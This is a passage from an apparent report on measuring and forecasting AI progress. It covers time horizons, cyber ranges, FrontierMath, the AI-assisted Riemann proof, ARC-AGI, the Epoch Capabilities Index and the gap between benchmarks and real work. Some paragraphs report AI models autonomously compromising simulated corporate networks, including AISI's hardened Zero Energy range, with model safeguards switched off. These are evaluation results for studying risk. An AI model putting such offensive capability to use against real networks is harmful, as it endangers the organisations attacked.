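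In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI fitted both trends to few models, but the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon over the same period. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

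Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest twelve hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could not say whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The token limit probably also makes the test understate how much newer models have improved, because they gain the most from more tokens. Without the limit, however, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

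AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, is a small corporate network with no active defence. The model starts inside the network, and the attack takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. A later version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

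Performance on short tasks does not fully predict performance on the ranges. AISI found that one open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The two Claude models came out about three months apart, so the open-weight model's lag behind the leaders depends on the kind of test.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder range called Zero Energy. Its designers gave this network stronger security and did not plant any route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a model starts on one machine with no login for the company's systems and has to gain administrative control of the company's research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports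 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

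A wrongly configured router made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The test therefore did not show whether they could have got in unaided. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He adds that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

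Zero Energy does not extend AISI's curve because it has no human time to compare the models with. The 12 successes also came from repeated attempts at one network, so they show that the model is reliable there but are little evidence of how many other networks it could break into. The failed prediction is better evidence of rapid progress, since AISI had more experience of testing these abilities than almost anyone. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as having no evidence that the acceleration will slow, which is a weaker claim than having evidence that it will continue.

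### Mathematics

In 2025, METR found that horizons on mock AIME papers doubled about every three months. But a school competition can only measure ability up to a certain level, and METR suggested FrontierMath as a future test because it could measure much higher levels. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level is Tier 4.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems.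 Faulty problems may have lowered some early models' scores, so the corrections could explain part of the rise, though hardly most of it.

Since then, the strongest evidence has come from problems that nobody had solved. Models cannot have memorised the solutions, but someone has to verify each proof before it counts as a success. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. The most famous claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

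Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step using basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

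A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers accepted the exported proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

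unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the verified results also include a generalised form of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not the broadest form. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. That listing is little reason for doubt, because the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

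Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a compact version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the machine checks. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all of the new code and that no mathematician had yet read it through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page explanation with help from several AI models, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* describes it as incomplete. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians have had similar trouble understanding OpenAI's proofs and question how useful the proofs are if nobody can learn from them.

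The proof almost certainly shows that people working with AI can now solve problems far beyond any benchmark. It is less clear how much Claude could have done alone. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he adapted a method from 1969 and found a substitute for a step that does not work for whole numbers. He credits Claude with the crucial steps after that and admits he is not yet an expert in them.

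A solved problem also does not give a point on a capability curve. A success rate would require knowing how many problems people tried and failed to solve with the same models, and a time horizon would require an estimate of how long mathematicians would have needed. The length of the proof cannot replace either figure, since Anthropic shortened the proof by more than 99% within a week.

### Abstract reasoning

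The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a model handles problems it has not practised. In the first version, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the model in small interactive environments whose rules it has to discover by acting. METR warned in 2025 that designers had built some visual puzzles to be harder for AI than for people, so scores on them may not reflect how well AI does ordinary work.

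The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% when the test was released, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model sees and remembers. The foundation obtained the lower score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. It obtained the higher score with a Provider Adapter harness, which included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of earlier moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the Standard score is the one to compare across models.

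A capability curve has to use the Standard scores, because nobody knows what earlier models would have scored with similar help. The 99.9% score is still relevant to what AI can do, since companies use models with software built around them. It also shows that better software can supply an ability the model appears to lack.

Models do worse on another test of learning from experience. *The future of AI* reports that when Epoch AI had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, they did not improve with practice and scored far below human experts. Newer models may still play better than older ones, but in July 2026 the models could not learn from repeated play, which most people do without trying, and no ARC-AGI score would have revealed this.

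### Computer use

OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. On the original version of the test, people completed about 73% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI. At that time, models could already do programming tasks that took people an hour or more.

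Part of the problem was inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's designers found in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined, often after the model had planned the right steps. METR doubts that this explains the whole gap, because models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure. Still, if much of the difficulty is in clicking, better tools could raise scores quickly without better reasoning. METR had no other benchmark with such short horizons, so it could not tell whether abilities that start far behind usually catch up.

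Testers can score longer computer tasks by counting only the tasks a model finishes, or by giving partial credit for the steps it gets right. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model has the same chance of success at each one and stops at its first mistake.

| Success at each step | Tasks finished | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 97% | 54% | 74% |

The stronger model raises the full-completion score from 12% to 54% and the partial-credit score from 40% to 74%. Comparing the weaker model's full-completion score with the stronger model's partial-credit score would give a misleading rise from 12% to 74%. Neither measure can be converted into the other without knowing where the mistakes occur. Full completion is more useful to someone who wants to delegate a whole job, while partial credit can show progress when models still finish almost nothing. AISI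 reports both measures for its 32-step network.

### Why scores jump

Percentage scores exaggerate changes in the pace of progress. A model with very low ability fails nearly every task, so a small improvement barely changes its score. In the middle of the range, the same improvement lets it solve many more tasks, and near the top few unsolved tasks remain. The score therefore follows an S-shaped curve even if ability rises steadily.

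Converting a score *s* to the log-odds of success, ln(*s*/(1−*s*)), removes this distortion if the logistic curve is right and the tasks are of similar difficulty. Suppose the log-odds rise by one every two months.

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Although the model improves at a constant rate, its score rises by 3 percentage points in the first two months and by 23 between months 6 and 8. It goes from 5% at month 2 to 98% at month 16, almost exactly matching the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the 14 months after its launch. Steady progress could therefore have produced the FrontierMath rise, but two scores are not enough to tell whether it did.

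The three comparable scores on ARC-AGI-3 show no sign of acceleration when measured in log-odds. The log-odds of the best score rose by about 1.1 a month from March to late July and by about 1.0 a month from then until early September. In percentage points, the best score rose by about 7 a month in the first period and about 24 a month in the second, which looks like a threefold acceleration. If the last score were the 99.9% from the other harness, the log-odds would appear to have risen more than five times as fast in the second period.

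Some tests also have steeper curves than others. On tasks of a single length with METR's average slope of 0.6, a model's horizon has to double almost ten times to raise its score from 5% to 95%, which takes more than three years at four months per doubling. With a slope of 2, the same rise would take three doublings, or one year. METR found that success fell much more steeply with task length on LiveCodeBench than on its own software tasks, so the same growth in horizon could raise scores on the two at very different speeds. A single hard problem such as Zero Energy is an extreme case, since a model may go from never solving it to always solving it after a modest improvement.

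New tests that do not saturate quickly are hard to design. In a May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI argued that designers of reasoning benchmarks now have to give up at least one of four things: using only text, keeping tasks short, making them easy to grade, and setting problems that human experts still solve better than AI.

Software does not look unusual among abilities that a computer can easily test. Hacking and several kinds of mathematics have improved at least as fast, and computer use was improving at a similar rate from a much lower level when METR measured it. Self-driving is the only ability with a measured trend that has improved slowly. It is also the only one that involves moving through the physical world, but one example with poor data is weak evidence that physical abilities generally improve more slowly.

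| Ability | Measure | Start | Latest value | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR, 50% horizon | 3.5 min (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 h (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) | Doubled every 131 days from 2023 to late 2025 |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI, 80% horizon with a token limit | 16 min (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025) | Too high to measure reliably (spring 2026) | Doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026 |
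| Hacking, hardened network | Zero Energy, runs completed | None (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) | No trend from one network |
| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME, 50% horizon | – | Within METR's 50–200 min group (2025) | Doubled about every 3 months |
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4, problems solved | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, then the last unsolved problem (September 2026) | Saturated in 14 months |
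| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Log-odds rose by about 1 a month |
| Computer use | OSWorld, original version | – | A little over 40%, people about 73% (2025) | Horizon doubled about as fast as for software |
| Self-driving | Tesla, time between interventions | – | – | Doubled about every 20 months up to 2025 |

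## Combined scores and the question of acceleration

Benchmarks such as FrontierMath Tier 4 saturate too quickly to show by themselves whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this by combining short-lived tests (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one long scale with a single score per model.

### How overlapping tests make one scale

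Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method with funding from Google DeepMind. They adapted it from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

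A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR uses the same curve for time horizons, but replaces ability with the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty with the logarithm of task length.

The slope determines how fast scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it must gain about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models more sharply than WeirdML does, but for a much shorter time.

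Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1, and three models, only one of which has taken both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, Model A's score of 50% puts its ability at 0 too. Model B scores 88% on the same test, which has log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2. Its 12% on the hard test has log-odds of −2, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above Model B's ability, at 4. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, which has log-odds of 1, so its ability is 5. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but the scale places them 5 units apart. It also predicts that Model C would score over 99% on the easy test and Model A about 2% on the hard one.

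Model C's estimated ability depends entirely on Model B. If Model B had scored 18% on the hard test, Model C's ability would be 4.5. An error in the slope would change the estimate more. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the original scores would give the test a difficulty of 3 and Model C an ability of 3.5, and Model B's results alone aren't enough to determine which slope is right. Giving Model A the hard test would hardly help, because its expected score is 1.8% with the shallower slope and 0.2% with the steeper one, which is less than one success on a 50-problem test in either case. Scores near 0 or 100% provide little information about slopes, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

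The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves them unchanged. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten also leaves them unchanged if every slope is divided by ten. Someone therefore has to fix two points, as on a thermometer. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any useful sense, but one can meaningfully say that models gained twice as much in one year as in another.

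Even that comparison depends on the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. A very different curve would space the models differently, and growth that looks steady on one scale could speed up or slow down on another.

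The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale. When they refitted their statistical model 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

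Epoch AI refits the whole index as new data arrive, so old scores change slightly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in one edition and 153.06 in a later one. The set of benchmarks changes too, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now included seven more.

### The best scores since GPT-4

These are some of the models that set a new record on release, from a table that Epoch AI kept up to August 2026.

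| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
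| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5's score is 6.4 points wide, equal to more than five months of progress at the faster rate. Its 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is therefore weak evidence that it is more capable.

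The best combined score has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Some forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research, which would make scores rise faster. Any such effect was not yet visible in this score by June 2026, though the error in Claude Fable 5's score alone could hide a change of three or four points a year.

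### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change earlier. It finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when ability began to rise by 0.69 of their units a year, up from 0.35. The rate increased by a factor of 1.95, just under the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration.

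A break of this kind is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as an alarm to prompt a closer look.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took that closer look in April, using four measures.

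| Measure | What it covers | Faster growth? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Combined Math Index | FrontierMath and several sets of competition problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, the fastest. A flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models only and checked its predictions for later models. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, and it dropped individual models or stretches of data to see whether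 the best curve changed.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on ECI, METR's time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI could therefore reject a constant pace since 2023, but it could not determine exactly how progress had sped up.

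These descriptions lead to different forecasts. Two straight lines suggest a one-time change in how developers build models, followed by steady progress at a new rate. A steepening curve suggests that the rate will keep rising. The ECI has followed a straight line since September 2024, which favours the first description, although less than two years of data cannot rule out a slight curve.

The three positive results also overlap. Both the ECI and the maths index include FrontierMath and competition mathematics, and all three measures cover many of the same models. The measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities whose results are harder to check automatically.

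WeirdML is also a programming test, but a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on working with few attempts and no tools, as WeirdML requires. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. If the result holds, the acceleration did not extend even to all kinds of coding.

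Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but the fitted line bends in April 2024, five months before the first of them. Part of that gap could be a statistical artifact, since a bent line fitted to data with a sudden jump will often bend before the jump. In Epoch AI's table, though, the best models without reasoning also improved faster, gaining about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 11 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the true difference may be much smaller, but it still seems that something besides reasoning helped. Epoch AI itself treats the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models as imperfect, because developers were also using more computing power to answer each question and doing more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

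### Converting points into task length

Forecasters often translate ECI scores into time horizons, because a score alone does not show what a model can do. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months.

The rule matches a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, with the horizon in minutes:

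$$\text{horizon}=e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

Under this formula, the horizon doubles each time *C* rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 differ by 0.84 in *C* and by 20 ECI points, so one doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points.

Forecasters who care about reliability apply the rule to the 80% horizon, but the evidence for it comes from the 50% horizon. Epoch AI does not name a success rate, but the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, which is fairly close to METR's original 2 hours 18 minutes at 50% and far from its 25 minutes at 80%. Using the rule at 80% means assuming that both horizons double together.

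*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicts time horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, and 18.8 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. For each model, the 50% horizon is about seven times the 80% horizon. METR's later figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview is consistent with 40 hours, but also with 20 hours. The predictions start from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Globaia reports that METR also used AECI to estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. AECI scores do not translate directly into ECI scores because, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organization, few results link Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones.

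The formula is based on only about 26 models that had both an ability estimate and a METR horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 16 of them and tested it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, so ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Nearly everything about AI has risen since 2023, so two measures can agree this well without being closely connected. The index still beat most single benchmarks, whose median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real bug reports, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average.

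METR's published horizons allow a rough check of the rule.

| Comparison | ECI gain | Doublings of the 50% horizon | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, original suite | 23.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, TH1.1 | 23.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 0.0 | 1.1 | – |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

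Over the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the rule works on the suite it was based on. On TH1.1, one doubling takes only four points, so a gain of 15 points a year would multiply the horizon by more than thirteen each year, compared with eight under the original rule. A forecaster who combines the old rule with new horizons will underestimate the rate of progress.

The rule is much less useful for comparing individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have ECI scores within a tenth of a point of each other, but Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 1.5 times as long on TH1.1 and more than twice as long on the original suite. Their 80% horizons on the original suite are almost equal, which fits their ECI scores better, but METR's 80% horizons are less trustworthy than its 50% horizons.

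### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues know that one number cannot fully describe a model, so they checked how much it misses. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, ability, difficulty and slope together gave an average R² of 0.81. Most of the variation in benchmark scores therefore follows one general ability, at least for the tests and models in Epoch AI's collection.

The exceptions form a pattern by developer. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, an image benchmark, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explain most of the variation in scores. One is close to the ECI, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", measures a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. This would help explain why Opus 4.5 has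 a longer horizon than GPT-5 on software tasks despite matching its ECI.

Abilities may also rise together because developers work on all of them at once, with larger models and better training each year. The correlation does not show that an ability would keep rising with the others if developers neglected it. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model trained for a single field can have a low ECI despite excelling in it.

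The method can also hide slow progress in an ability that lags in every model. Suppose models become much better at mathematics each year but only slightly better at some kind of planning. Scores on a planning benchmark will then rise slowly as the index goes up. The formula has no separate ability for planning, so it gives the benchmark a shallow slope. The index keeps climbing at the same rate, and the slow progress appears only in that slope, which few readers look at. WeirdML's shallow slope could mean that its problems vary widely in difficulty or that models improve slowly at what it tests, and the fit cannot distinguish between the two.

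Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate scores for particular fields but keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index. This is a reasonable way to find that one model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but it is poorly suited to detecting when a whole field has fallen behind, because the general slopes already account for much of the lag.

Developers could also raise the index by training for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers had used in their own publicity with benchmarks they had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised set, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large. This is mild evidence that training for publicised benchmarks has not raised the index much, but it does not show whether both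 kinds of benchmark overstate what models can do at work.

### Gaps in the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. The audit uses evidence published up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model.

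Only seven of the 62 models in the sample have both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR 50% horizon. The overlap is small because developers of closed models seldom disclose computing power and METR had measured none of the open-weight models. Estimates of computing power were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026. This is a serious gap for forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's original model, which depended on linking computing power to METR horizons.

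Changes to the tests cause a different problem. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its suite, and found that one doubling on the original suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on TH1.1. This stretch is why five ECI points per doubling become four. With seven systems, the figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, and METR would need about 31 shared systems to detect a 10% stretch reliably. Costa's calculation also treats the original horizons as exact, which usually makes this kind of estimate too low.

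The choice of units can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa made a similar comparison between two general-knowledge tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, using six systems. The spread of scores was about equal on both tests in log-odds, but 1.3 times as wide on MMLU-Pro in percentage points. Depending on the units, an analyst could conclude that MMLU-Pro stretches the scale or that it doesn't, and six systems are too few to settle which is right.

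METR supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, or 73%. A mistake in METR's task lengths would affect many of these results at once, so they are not independent confirmations of a trend. Costa chose the systems partly for an analysis of computing power and horizons, which probably inflates METR's share. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Costa describes the sample as selective. The ECI draws on many more sources than the audit does, but a forecaster who converts it into a time horizon is relying on METR again.

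## Whether test scores carry over to real work

A forecaster who treats METR's chart as a record of what AI can do on the job assumes that test scores carry over to real work. This is the transfer premise, the second in the case for short timelines. Researchers now have good evidence of a large gap between test results and real work, but much weaker evidence on whether the gap is widening.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

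METR needs tasks that a program can score, so the instructions define success exactly, and the model works alone with everything it needs in the test environment. A mistake affects only the score for that run, so an agent that completed nineteen tasks and wiped a shared database during the twentieth would still score 95%. METR calls its tasks much cleaner than most paid work, in which people have to deal with each other and no program can score how well they have done.

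Kwa and colleagues quantified this difference by scoring METR's longer tasks for messiness. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models do worse on the messier tasks but improve on them about as fast as on the others. This gives some support for premise 2, but only for tasks in the less messy half of the scale.

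METR's contractors are as new to each task as the models are, but an employer would compare the model with someone who has worked on the project for years, remembers why earlier attempts failed, and knows whom to ask.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In August 2025, METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on the same work. It gave 18 real requests for changes to open-source software to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, which has 100,000. METR ran the tests that the original programmers had written for each change. Its staff then reviewed the agent's code to judge whether a maintainer could accept it.

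The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was good enough to accept without changes. It lacked documentation or proper tests of its own, or it was badly written. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, which is about a third of the average 1.3 hours an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

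Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so a pass rate somewhat below half is roughly as expected for tasks of this length. The benchmark result carried over fairly well to real software when a program did the scoring, and most of the drop came from replacing that automated scoring. Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the agent would have had to do far better to produce work usable without repair.

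Based on METR's figures, a passing solution saves about 52 of the 78 minutes, and the agent produces one 38% of the time, so it could save roughly 20 minutes per task on average. A developer who spends more than 20 minutes per task writing instructions, waiting, and telling good solutions from bad ones would finish sooner without the agent.

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which maintainers of software used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written solutions. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. METR accounted for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human code too. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human contributors, they could not respond to the reviewers' comments. Some of the rejected solutions probably needed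 only one more round of revision.

Even so, a rejection rate of this size sharply lowers reliability. If reviewers turned down half of all passing work at every task length, no model could succeed more than 50% of the time, so none would have an 80% horizon. Reviewers are probably more lenient with very short tasks, where there is less to get wrong, so a model judged this way might have an 80% horizon of a few minutes.

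### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can study transfer more directly, since they have records of what their own staff ask agents to do. OpenAI published the first such figures in September 2026, covering January to July. An AI classifier checked coding-agent sessions for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

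This procedure's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the opposite of METR's. The tasks are real, and the people who set them wanted the results. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, an AI judged the outcomes, and OpenAI estimated the human times, whereas METR often measured them. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also bias the findings in either direction. Tasks with clear outcomes may be easier than average because they resemble tests, or researchers may leave clear evidence mainly when something has gone wrong.

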